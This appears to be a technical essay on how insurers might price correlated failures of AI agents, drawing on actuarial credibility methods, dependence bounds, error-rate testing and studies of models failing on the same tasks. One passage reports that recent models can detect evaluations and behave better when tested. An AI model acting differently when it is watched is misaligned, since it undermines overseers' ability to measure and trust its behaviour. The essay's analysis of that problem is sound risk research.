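An actuary with no group to borrow from can start with a prior, usually from experts, and update it as years go by. The gamma–Poisson model is the usual tool. It treats the number of shocks in a year as Poisson with an unknown rate, and describes the uncertainty about that rate with a gamma distribution. If the prior has mean m and is worth b years of data, then after k shocks in n years the new mean is

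(b·m + k)/(b + n)

This is again a credibility formula, with weight n/(n + b) on the observed frequency k/n. With an expert prior of 1% a year worth 100 years of data, the estimate after three clean years is 1/103, or 0.97%, and the insurer's own experience gets a weight of 3/103, about 3%. By comparison, a prior worth 1,000 policy-years for a policy's own failure rate would keep only 25% of the weight after the same three years.

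How many years the prior is worth hardly matters as long as nothing happens:

| Prior of 1%, worth | After three clean years | After one shock in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.77% | 8.5% |
| 100 years | 0.97% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 years | 1.00% | 1.1% |

The choice of b matters a great deal after a first shock, and by then it is too late to choose it impartially. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues, 2014) reproduces a former employee's account of how the British bank HBOS rated one such event. An outside adviser estimated that it would happen once in 100,000 years. The bank thought this too optimistic and, as the employee recalled, submitted once in 10,000 years. The event happened a year and a half later. If the bank had treated its figure as worth 10,000 years of data, the gamma–Poisson formula would then have changed the estimate only to about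 once in 5,000 years.

Only the mean of the distribution matters for next year's capital, because next year either has a shock or does not. Suppose two experts have priors that each carry as much weight as 100 years of data, one with a mean of 1% and the other with a mean of 0.4%. In the example, the first prior implies about 488 units of capital on top of premiums and the second only 12. Three years without a shock lower the estimates to 0.97% and 0.39%, so the gap between the capital figures stays almost exactly the same. The first expert's estimate would take 100 years without a shock to fall to 0.5%.

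### Loan portfolios without defaults

Banks have a similar problem with loans to governments and other banks, which can go for years without a default. To estimate a nonzero default probability for such portfolios without guessing, Pluto and Tasche used the upper confidence bound. For 800 borrowers with no defaults in a year, assuming independence, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/800), or 0.37%.

They then split the borrowers into three grades, with 100 in the best, 400 in the middle and 300 in the worst. If the ranking is right, the best grade cannot be riskier than the others, so the most cautious assumption about it is that all 800 borrowers are equally risky. This gives the best grade a bound of 0.37%. The bound for the worst grade uses only its own 300 borrowers and is 0.99%. Pluto and Tasche call this "most prudent estimation". An insurer could rank AI agents this way, for instance by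 how much money each can spend without human approval.

They then let defaults depend on each other through the one-factor model behind the Gaussian copula. The probability of a year without defaults is then the average of (1 − p(z))ⁿ over the common factor Z, and the 95% bound is the default probability that makes this average equal to 5%. With a latent correlation of 12%, the lowest value that the Basel II banking rules used for corporate loans, the 95% bound for the 800 borrowers rises from 0.37% to 1.31%. At 99.9% confidence, it rises from 0.86% to 5.29%. The bounds rise because a year without defaults may just have been a good year for everyone, so 800 surviving borrowers provide less evidence than 800 independent observations.

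Correlation also reduces how much extra borrowers lower the bound. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, calculated bounds for portfolios with exactly one default. Increasing the number of borrowers from 125 to 2,000 lowers the 90% bound from 3.08% to 0.19% if defaults are independent, a 16-fold reduction. With a latent correlation of 24%, the bound falls from 10.7% to 1.87%, less than sixfold. Extra years help more. With five years without defaults instead of one, Pluto and Tasche get a 95% bound of 0.16% for the 800 borrowers. This keeps the 12% correlation between borrowers and assumes that good and bad years are only weakly linked over time.

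These results depend heavily on the one-factor model. If AI agents instead fail only in a common shock that has annual probability π and hits half of them, the probability of a clean year is almost exactly 1 − π, whether the insurer covers 800 agents or 80,000. After one clean year, the upper bound on π at 95% confidence is 95%, so the bound on each agent's failure probability is 47.5%, compared with 1.31% under the one-factor model with the same data.

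Tasche reports complaints that the method is too conservative and that the choice of confidence level is arbitrary. His Bayesian alternative starts from a uniform prior, under which every default probability between 0 and 100% is equally likely, and uses the mean of the updated distribution as the estimate. With k defaults among n independent borrowers, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One default among 1,000 borrowers gives 0.20%, and ruling out default probabilities above 10% makes no visible difference.

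The estimate loses that stability when each observation is a year rather than a borrower. After three years without a shock, the same formula gives an annual shock frequency of 1/5, or 20%. Ruling out frequencies above 10% lowers the estimate to 4.7%. A prior that looks neutral with 1,000 borrowers largely determines the answer with three years of data, so the method still requires expert judgement about rare shocks.

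### Combining own losses, industry data and experts

An insurer may have a short loss record of its own, some industry figures, and the opinions of a few experts. Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2009), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, show how to combine a bank's loss data with one other source. They warn that loss data of every kind tend to leave out companies that collapsed, which is a problem when estimating very large losses.

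Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data*, extended the approach to all three sources at once. Industry data set a gamma prior for the yearly loss rate λ, with shape α and a worth of b years. The company's own losses are Poisson. Each expert's opinion varies around the true rate with a relative error of 1/√ξ, so a larger ξ means a more precise expert. After k losses in n years, and with M experts whose average opinion is e, the updated distribution of λ is proportional to

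λ^(α − 1 − Mξ + k) · exp[−(b + n)λ − Mξe/λ]

Their worked example assumes a true rate of 0.6 losses a year, an industry average of 0.5, and one expert who puts the company's rate at 0.7 with a relative error of 50%. They simulated 15 years of losses, and the first four had none. After those four years, the company's own record alone gives an estimate of zero. Adding the industry prior raises it to 0.32, and adding the expert's opinion as well raises it to 0.50. An expert who wrongly said 0.4 would still have improved the estimate, from 0.32 to 0.38. By year 15, with ten losses on record, all the methods give estimates between 0.61 and 0.67 when the expert's opinion is the original 0.7.

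The insurer's problem is harder than this example, where a loss every other year soon corrects a bad expert estimate. Suppose again that the prior shock frequency is 1% a year, with the weight of 100 years of data, and that three years have passed without a shock. One expert who says 2%, with the same relative error of 50%, moves the estimate from 0.97% to about 1.9%. Ten experts who all say 2% move it only slightly further, to 2.0%, but they reduce the standard deviation of the updated distribution from about 0.8 percentage points with one expert to 0.3, so the estimate looks quite precise even though the insurer has seen no shocks.

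This result is too optimistic if the ten experts read the same reports, because the formula treats their errors as independent and unbiased. Lambrigger and colleagues point out that real experts' errors are positively correlated, so adding experts can reduce the uncertainty only so far. The insurer has the same problem with its AI agents, whose errors are also correlated.

### Knowing only the individual failure rates

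A more cautious approach is to assume nothing about dependence and calculate the whole range of losses that remains possible. In *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation*, Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf (2013) take the distribution of each individual loss as given and look for the smallest and largest value at risk of the total across the ways the losses could depend on one another. They also provide an algorithm for portfolios with many different losses.

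In the worst case consistent with a 2% failure rate, all the agents in the example portfolio fail together once in 50 years and none fails at any other time. The one-in-200-year loss is then 1,000 units. In the mildest case, exactly 20 agents fail every year. The tail value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years, can therefore be anywhere from 20 to 1,000 units.

The one-in-200-year loss can be even lower than 20. If all the agents fail together in one year out of 200, and 15 or 16 fail in each of the other 199, the year when they all fail falls just beyond the cut-off and the one-in-200-year loss is 16.

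Bank regulators once defaulted to the top of the range. Peters, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2009) explain in *Dynamic operational risk* that the Basel II rules required a bank to add up the values at risk of its separate operational risks unless it could defend its own correlation estimates. Each agent in the example fails more often than once in 200 years, so its one-in-200-year loss is one unit. Adding up these losses gives 1,000 units of capital for an expected loss of 20, and no customer would pay for that much capital.

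Bernard and Vanduffel (2015), in *A New Approach to Assessing Model Risk in High Dimensions*, object that such bounds are wide because they ignore everything an analyst knows about dependence. Including that knowledge can sometimes make the bounds much narrower. *Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty and an Order Constraint* (2021) considers two heavy-tailed losses, one of which can never exceed the other. Including this constraint narrows the range for the average of the values at risk between the 99.5% and 99.9% levels from 679–1,209 to 1,012–1,085.

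Other facts narrow the range less. Knowing that all the losses are positively correlated does not narrow the range of the one-in-200-year loss in the example portfolio, because the arrangements that produce 16 and 1,000 both have positive correlations already. Embrechts and colleagues nevertheless mention positive correlation as an example of information that narrows the range. Knowing that the pairwise correlation is exactly 0.12 narrows it only to between 17 and about 707. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) has a similar result for loans with a default rate of 0.3% and a correlation of one sixth. The number of defaults at the 99% level can be anywhere from 1 to 22, while a standard model with a beta-distributed default rate gives 9.

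An analyst could also assume that failures are independent once a common factor is fixed. *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk* (Ansari and Lütkebohmert, 2024) makes this assumption for loans. In the example, it rules out agents that take turns failing and raises the lower end of the range to about 30. The upper end stays at 1,000 unless the analyst also limits how bad the factor can get.

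Bernard and Vanduffel divide the possible outcomes into a region where the analyst trusts a fitted model and a region where the analyst does not. In one test, they add 20 normally distributed risks, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst knows nothing about how the risks depend on each other, the standard deviation of the total could be anything from 0 to 20. If the analyst trusts a model with independent risks in a region that contains 98% of the probability, the range shrinks to between 4.40 and 5.65. However, they find that the range for value at risk at very high confidence levels can stay wide even when the analyst knows the joint distribution almost perfectly.

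Suppose the insurer of the example portfolio knows exactly how its agents behave in 99 years out of 100, but for the remaining year knows only the average number of failures, 508. That average could come from a shock that always disables about half the agents, or from one that disables all of them about half the time and hardly any otherwise. The one-in-200-year loss can still be anywhere from about 32 to 1,000 units because the insurer knows too little about the shock years.

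These methods help to estimate two of the four quantities, the shock frequency and the loss per failure. After three clean years, a prior worth 100 years still has about 97% of the weight in the estimate of shock frequency, so the accuracy of that estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. Credibility can improve the estimate of the loss per failure from a modest number of ordinary claims, provided that a failure in a shock costs about as much as any other. There are no data on the share hit until the first shock occurs. If that shock disabled half of 1,000 agents, the insurer would know the share hit by shocks of that kind to within about 1.6 percentage points, but would still have no data on other kinds. These methods do not help to estimate the spread factor, because counts of failures do not show which failure caused which.

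## Pricing from the measured error rates of AI systems

A common shock may take decades to show up in an insurer's records, but anyone with a test set can count an AI system's ordinary mistakes. An insurer can give the system 10,000 tasks with known answers and see how many it gets wrong. Several insurers and researchers use the AI error rate in place of past claims, with a calculation along these lines:

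expected yearly loss = decisions per year × AI error rate × chance that an error causes a claim × cost of the claim

The agent mentioned earlier handles 10,000 requests a year with an AI error rate of 1%. If one mistake in 5,000 leads to a claim of one unit, the expected annual loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × 1/5,000 × 1 = 0.02 units, which matches the portfolio's 2% failure probability. Insurers can get the number of requests from the customer's usage records and the error rate from a test. They mostly have to assume the share of mistakes that lead to claims, which depends on who checks the agent's work, whether the company can reverse a wrong payment and whether anyone sues.

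### Two kinds of error with different costs

Suppose a company receives 100,000 invoices a year, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and uses an AI filter to stop the fraudulent ones. The filter can let a fraudulent invoice through (a false negative) or block a genuine one (a false positive). Let it miss 1% of the fraudulent invoices and block 0.5% of the genuine ones, with these illustrative costs:

| Error | Invoices at risk | Errors | Chance of a loss | Cost | Expected loss |
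|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent invoice paid | 1,000 | 10 | 80% | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Genuine invoice blocked | 99,000 | 495 | 10% | $200 | $9,900 |

The first AI filter has an expected loss of $49,900 and an overall error rate of about 0.5%. A second filter that misses 100 frauds and blocks 405 genuine invoices makes the same number of errors, but its expected loss is $408,100. An insurer therefore needs the confusion matrix, the full table of right and wrong answers by type.

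*Insuring Algorithmic Operations* (2026) uses this method to price "algorithmic operations liability", the legal liability of a business whose automated decisions harm customers, employees or trading partners. It starts from the expected cost of false positives and false negatives, so an insurer still has to decide what each kind of error costs. It then adjusts the error rates for drift, meaning change after the system goes into use. If the invoice filter's miss rate rises steadily from 1% to 3% over the year, it averages 2%, and the loss from missed fraud doubles to $80,000. The method also uses credibility weighting for customers with few claims of their own and adds surcharges for uncertainty and extreme losses.

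The cost of an error can be estimated from data unrelated to the AI system. In *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, Ge and Zhu (2023) price a false positive from an automated Covid test at 20% of the patient's daily output for each day of quarantine, because one study found that productivity fell by about that much when people worked from home. They calculate the total loss as the number of users multiplied by the sum of two random amounts, the loss from a single error and a loss from the system's inherent unpredictability. Because the formula applies the same random sum to every user, the standard deviation of the total loss grows in proportion to the number of users, and adding users to the pool does not reduce the standard deviation per user. Ge and Zhu recognize that AI errors can affect many patients quickly. The AI system they cite reads a scan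 in 0.744 minutes, compared with 3.623 for a doctor, so a faulty system can misdiagnose nearly five times as many patients in the same time.

### Guarantees of performance

The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 through aiSure. In an example from Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, a vendor guarantees that its model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. If the model catches fewer, Munich Re pays for the resulting losses. The podcast Data Science Conversations lists guarantees of 99.9% for preventing card fraud and 100% for detecting faults in solar panels. The insurer Mosaic now sells aiSure-backed cover of up to €15 million. Its head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the threshold varies by model.

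To set a price, Munich Re first reviews how the vendor builds, monitors and updates the model, then estimates the chance of underperformance from historical performance data (Munich Re, *Frequently Asked Questions*). The review covers stress tests and how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data, according to *Insuring AI*, a 2023 talk by Prosiegel, a Munich Re underwriter. Munich Re staff have also worked on pricing single decisions. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to estimate the probability that a classifier gets a given case wrong. One way is to correct the classifier's own probabilities, which are often overconfident. These methods all assume that future cases will resemble past ones.

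Prosiegel describes the insured risk as "errors above expectation". When a system handles many cases, chance contributes very little to that risk. Suppose a model's true detection rate for fraud is 99.5% and its vendor guarantees 99%. With 1,000 frauds a year, the model misses five on average, and the chance that it misses more than ten, which would trigger a payment, is a little over 1%. With 10,000 frauds a year, chance alone would break the guarantee less than once in a billion years. A payment at that volume almost certainly means that the model got worse or was never as good as the data suggested. Either problem can affect every customer who uses the same model.

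Munich Re describes the cover as suited to frequent, small losses. According to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*, the Mosaic policy leaves outages and data breaches to the customer's cyber and technology policies. Even a long claims history from policies like Mosaic's would therefore contain no provider-wide outages.

### Pricing agents from their action records

A single error rate describes an agent's risk poorly, because a mistake that is harmless in a test folder may be ruinous in a live database. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* prices an agent's risk from traces, the logs of the tools it uses and the messages it sends during a task. Fixed rules score each action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. The score for how hard an action is to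 undo multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data scores zero. Further rules combine the scores with the customer's assets and the contract terms to estimate the probability and cost of a claim.

The data are 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real runs, mostly by coding agents. The dollar scale of the losses comes from 31 public cases. In the simulated portfolio, pricing by trace lowers the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task, compared with one flat price for the product. However, the same set of rules supplies the "true" losses used to measure that error, so the low figure means that the prices follow the rules closely, and the rules could still be wrong about real claims. Experts who audited 300 traces accepted 295 of the labels, which the paper takes as support for the labels but not for the size of the losses. On 5,000 real coding runs, the score ranked a failed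 run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The premium adds a charge for bad outcomes:

premium = (1 + g)·E[L] + h·(average of L in the worst 5% of cases)

Here L is one customer's loss, and g and h are loadings that the insurer chooses. In the simulations, the heavier of two tail loadings raised how often premiums covered claims and administrative costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, although fewer customers bought insurance. However, the formula includes nothing about other customers, so the premium per agent is the same whether a thousand agents fail independently or together, provided each has the same L.

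The paper models shared failures with a separate formula. If a systemic event occurs with probability q and raises the average loss per customer from m₀ to m₁, the variance of the average loss in a very large portfolio approaches q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)². The values of q and m₁ do not come from the traces. For the example portfolio with a common shock, the formula accounts for almost all of the standard deviation of 49 units.

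### Paying on a measured threshold

Schneider and Szpruch, in *The New Frontier*, propose tying insurance directly to continuous monitoring of an AI system's inputs, outputs and dependencies. A policy could pay when the system's accuracy or reliability falls below an agreed threshold, and the premium could depend on the number of decisions or model calls. Customers with better testing and governance would pay less. Speakers at a panel described in *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026) discussed a parametric version, in which a measured change in performance triggers the payout. It would need usage data that neither the insurer nor the customer can tamper with.

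With a fixed-payout parametric policy, the insurer no longer has to estimate the chance that an error causes harm, which is the hardest part of the calculation. The customer takes on that uncertainty, since the payout may be larger or smaller than the actual loss. These policies make shared failures easier to see but do not make them less likely. If 300 policies are tied to the measured accuracy of the same model, one bad update can trigger all 300 on the same day.

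*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report whose contributors include Szpruch, calculates the price by multiplying severity, probability and exposure by factors for the system's design, its sector and accumulation, then dividing by one minus the profit margin. The probability comes from tests under realistic conditions. Red teaming, a deliberate attempt to make the system fail, indicates how severe a loss could get. Neither kind of test determines the accumulation factor, which the report describes as the most uncertain part of the price. In the example portfolio, this factor could account for most of the premium. If investors want a 10% annual return on their capital, 12 units of capital raise the premium from 20 units to 21.2, while the 488 units needed for the common shock raise it to 68.8.

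### What the average leaves out

Testing can measure an AI system's average error rate very precisely. If an agent gets 100 of 10,000 test tasks wrong, its measured error rate is 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, and a million tasks would reduce the standard error to 0.01 points. But the average doesn't measure how much agents' errors overlap or when they occur. If 1,000 agents attempt the same 10,000 tasks and each gets 100 wrong, the average error rate is 1% whether they all fail on the same 100 tasks or each fails on its own selection. (The next section covers tests of how far different models' errors overlap.) Similarly, 100 errors in a year could occur at a rate of about two a week or all on the morning after an update.

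The test also measures performance on the test tasks, but the insurer needs to know how the system will perform on the customer's work. According to Prosiegel, that work can diverge from the test tasks in two ways: the mix of inputs can change, or the right answer to a given input can change. If the filter in the earlier example stays the same but the share of fraudulent invoices doubles to 2%, its overall error rate rises only from 0.505% to 0.51%, while the expected loss rises by 80% to $89,800. A wave of fraud would probably reach many insured companies in the same year. Buckley describes how the property company Zillow used an algorithm that had priced houses well in tests, then lost $300 million in market conditions outside the algorithm's training data.

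Model updates cause a similar problem. Munich Re cites research in which GPT-4's performance fell over time, and notes that companies building on such a model often cannot tell when or how its provider changes it. Munich Re may pause the guarantee, change the threshold or charge more if a foundation model gets worse or is expected to. These terms limit the insurer's loss, but a pause leaves customers without cover when many of them may need it.

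Recent models can also recognise tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be lower than its rate in use, and more tests of the same kind will repeat the bias. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that an absence of observed failures does not prove reliability in other settings, and tells readers to weigh its results against evidence that the model can detect evaluations. According to Transformer, the testing group Apollo concluded that this awareness made low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model's alignment. The bias is probably smaller for simple slips, such as misreading a figure, because the model is trying to get the answer right in both settings. An insurer should put little weight on a low test rate for deliberate shortcuts or unauthorised actions.

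### How a mistake in the shared rate makes losses dependent

An insurer that prices 1,000 policies from one test repeats any error in that test across all 1,000. This estimation uncertainty makes the losses dependent from the insurer's point of view, even if the agents share no component and never fail for a common reason.

Let μ be the insurer's best estimate of the yearly failure probability and τ the standard deviation of its uncertainty about the true value Θ. For a known Θ, failures are independent, with mean nΘ and variance nΘ(1 − Θ). Averaging that variance over the possible values of Θ, and adding the variance of the mean nΘ, gives

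Var(N) = nμ(1 − μ) + n(n − 1)τ²

In the example portfolio, n is 1,000 and μ is 2%. If τ is one percentage point, the first term of the variance is 19.6 and the second is 99.9, so the standard deviation of the total loss rises from 4.4 to about 10.9 units. The pairwise correlation is τ²/[μ(1 − μ)], which is only 0.005 here. If a beta distribution describes the uncertainty, the one-in-200-year loss rises from 32 to about 58 units, and the insurer needs 38 units of capital instead of 12.

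The 2% claim rate is the product of the AI's error rate and the chance that an error causes a claim, so most of its uncertainty comes from the less certain factor. If the insurer knows the error rate to within 10% and the chance that an error causes a claim to within 50%, the relative uncertainty of the product is about √(0.1² + 0.5²), or 51%, which is roughly one percentage point on a rate of 2%. Testing the system on ten times as many tasks would hardly reduce this uncertainty, because it would improve only the estimate of the error rate.

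Adding policies hardly helps either. As the portfolio grows, the standard deviation as a share of the mean falls towards τ/μ, which is 50% here, but not below it. Independent mistakes in the estimated rates do reduce the standard deviation. If the portfolio contains four groups of 250 agents and the mistakes are independent between groups, it is about 6.7 units instead of 10.9. If the mistakes were independent for every agent, it would return to 4.4. Four tests from the same testing firm, with the same assumption about harm, would not make the mistakes independent.

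Uncertainty about the failure rate shrinks quickly once claims arrive, unlike uncertainty about a rare shock. One year of the portfolio gives 1,000 observations, which estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. Combining them with the original estimate lowers τ from 1 percentage point to about 0.4, and the standard deviation of next year's loss to about 6 units. This works only if next year's agents behave like last year's. A major update makes the old claims less relevant and can raise τ again for every customer of that model at once.

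### Loadings, confidence bounds and retests

The simplest remedy is a safety loading, an extra charge on top of the expected loss. If the insurer charges for a failure rate of 3% instead of 2%, it collects 30 units and breaks even when the true rate is one standard deviation above its estimate. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies that buy AI insurance, uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95 to cover expected losses, stress losses, expenses and capital costs. If the example insurer multiplied its expected loss alone by 2.95, it would collect 59 units. That would roughly cover the one-in-200-year loss when the failure rate is uncertain, but only about 12% of the 508-unit loss when there is a common shock. The multiplier is an assumed setting in the simulation, so it provides no evidence about the right loading for real policies.

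An insurer can also replace the measured rate with an upper confidence bound. The one-sided 95% bound is about 1.2% for 100 errors in 10,000 tasks, and 0.03% for no errors in the same number of tasks. The bound accounts only for chance in the choice of test tasks. Unrepresentative tasks, a model that behaves differently under test, and a wrong assumption about how often errors cause harm are probably larger sources of uncertainty.

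Insurers can account for updates by retesting, if they do it soon enough. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends frequent technical tests, for example every quarter. But if a provider releases five versions a year, quarterly tests would miss at least one, so tests should follow releases instead of the calendar. Tests also need to be large. If an update doubles an AI system's error rate from 1% to 2%, a test with 1,000 tasks will find about 20 errors instead of 10, and chance can sometimes hide that difference. A test with 10,000 tasks will find about 200 instead of 100, which is almost impossible to miss. Competition may push insurers to test less. At the panel that Buckley describes, Szpruch recalled that buyers of cyber insurance often chose the insurers that examined their security least.

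### Running one fault through many deployments

All of these tests study one system at a time. An insurer could learn how many systems a shared fault would disable by introducing it into copies of many customers' deployments and counting the failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a related practice, chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately damage part of a system, for example by corrupting one agent's output, to see whether the problem spreads to the rest.

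Suppose the insurer draws 100 of its 1,000 customers at random and gives each customer's agent the same faulty model update. If 50 fail, the estimated share of customers affected is 50%, with a 95% range of about 40% to 60%. In the example portfolio, this would put the loss in a year with that shock between about 410 and 610 units. An ordinary error rate could not produce so narrow a range. The test has to include each customer's filters, spending limits and human checks, because these determine whether a wrong output becomes a claim. A test of the model alone would probably overstate how many agents cause a loss, because it would count every agent that makes the mistake.

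The result applies only to the fault tested. A forged document might get past 5% of the deployments, while the withdrawal of a model might stop all of them. An insurer with 1,000 test runs would probably learn more from testing 20 faults on 50 deployments each than from testing one fault on 1,000 deployments, though each estimate would be less precise. The tests would still cover only faults that somebody had thought of.

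Error rates mainly help to estimate the probability that a deployment fails on its own. Shared losses depend on four other quantities. Fault tests can help to estimate the share of deployments hit, and red teaming and the costs of similar human mistakes can help to estimate the loss per failure. The shock frequency has to come from other sources, because fault tests do not measure how often a fault will occur in practice. The spread factor does too, because one customer's failure cannot reach another when deployments are tested separately.

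## Tests of whether different AI models fail on the same tasks

To test whether AI systems fail on the same tasks, researchers give several systems an identical set of tasks and compare the results on each one, since average error rates do not show this overlap. Software engineers ran similar tests on programs long before language models existed. Some hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write their own versions of a program and combining the outputs by vote, which works well only if the versions seldom fail on the same inputs.

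Knight and Leveson published the classic test of this idea, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar readings to determine whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before being run on a million random ones. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time.

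Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, where fewer than one was expected, and eight failed at once on two tests. Students at one university had made the same mistakes as students at the other. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to reduce such shared failures.

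### Why hard inputs are enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programmers who never communicate should still produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the fraction of programmers whose program fails on input x. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this gives

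P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the value expected if the models fail independently. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose programs receive two kinds of input equally often. All programs handle the easy kind correctly, and 20% fail on the hard kind. The average program fails on 10% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1%. The true figure is half of 0.2², or 2%. The extra percentage point is the variance of θ, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. The chance that ten programs all fail together is tiny, but it is 512 times what it would be if failures were independent.

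This is the mixture model from the section on common shocks, with a failure rate that varies between tasks instead of between years. If some tasks make every program fail, so that θ is 1, the joint failure rate cannot fall below the frequency of those tasks, however many programs are used. Using different methods can help, because a task that is hard for one method may be easy for another. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to this case and shows that diverse methods reduce the probability of simultaneous failure.

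### AI agents that write the same program

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of these produced a program that passed the 200 trial cases. In the million-test run, 27 of these programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

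The most common mistake again concerned three points. The program had to find the smallest circle that contains them, but many agents wrote code for the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The published failure counts and voting results imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. Those 18 came from several agent systems and all three languages. One misconception affected 38% of the programs, although all of them had passed the same entry test, and insurers rarely have such a direct measurement of a shared failure.

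Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used many small tasks instead of one large one. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. On average, 66% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did. Voting among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% if all five came from one model.

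Nogueira and colleagues also varied the instructions. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to find an unconventional solution, hardly changed which tests its programs failed. Changing the programming language made a modest difference, and changing the model made a larger one. If the same holds outside programming, an insurer gains little diversification from two customers who use the same model with different prompts. The percentages probably would not carry over, because the researchers removed very easy and very hard problems and discarded programs that failed basic checks.

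### Agreement on wrong answers

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models and takes most of its data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and more options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

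Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on the larger leaderboard. These effects are small compared with the agreement between models with no known connection. The trading experiment by Ross and colleagues used only seven models, so it could easily have missed a same-company effect of this size.

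More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes. On the smaller leaderboard, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with an average partner about 5.5 points more often. Kim and colleagues conclude that models' errors are converging as the models improve. But mistakes in the answer key would create some of the same pattern. When the key is wrong, accurate models tend to agree on the right answer and are scored as making the same error.

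Nogueira and colleagues found a different pattern in code, where the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, since one measures agreement on a wrong answer and the other measures failure on the same tests. But it remains unclear whether better models will make an insurer's losses more or less dependent on one another, so it would be premature to price in a trend in either direction.

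The measure used by Kim and colleagues is also of limited use to insurers because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often both fail. An insurer also pays for both failures whether or not the mistakes are identical. The random baseline is easy to exceed because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who took the same exam would probably also share wrong answers more often than the baseline predicts.

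Their data do show hidden connections between models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. An insurer that measured accumulation by the provider named in each contract would have counted them as two separate exposures.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers ranked applicants independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer ranked résumés with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared error may explain only part of the difference.

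### Fitting a Gaussian copula to AI errors

An actuary might try to summarise this overlap with the Gaussian copula from the section on common shocks. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, fitted one to the errors of 12 models on 8,366 true-or-false medical statements. They used each model's error rate to set the cut-off for its hidden score. For each pair of models, they chose the correlation between hidden scores that reproduced how often both were wrong. The average correlation was 0.55, with values of about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and about 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families.

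They simulated errors from the fitted copula and compared how many models were wrong at once in the simulation and in the data. The two distributions matched closely. They also derived a formula for a very large group of models with the same error rate e, below one half, and the same latent correlation r. The probability that most of the group is wrong on a given statement is

Φ[Φ⁻¹(e)/√r]

With e = 25% and r = 0.55, this is about 18%. If the errors were independent, it would approach zero as the group grew.

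The close match is only limited evidence that the fit holds for extreme events. The group was small, and cases in which nine or more of the 12 models erred were rare, so a gap in that part of the distribution would be hard to see on a chart. The questions were also true-or-false, so a model that guesses is right half the time, which makes it unlikely that all 12 are wrong.

### Sixty-seven models on the same problems

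Chen examined the rare cases in which every model fails. The main test used 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small models that anyone can download. Of the 330 mathematics problems that all 67 had attempted, there were 17 that every model got wrong. The joint failure rate was 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%.

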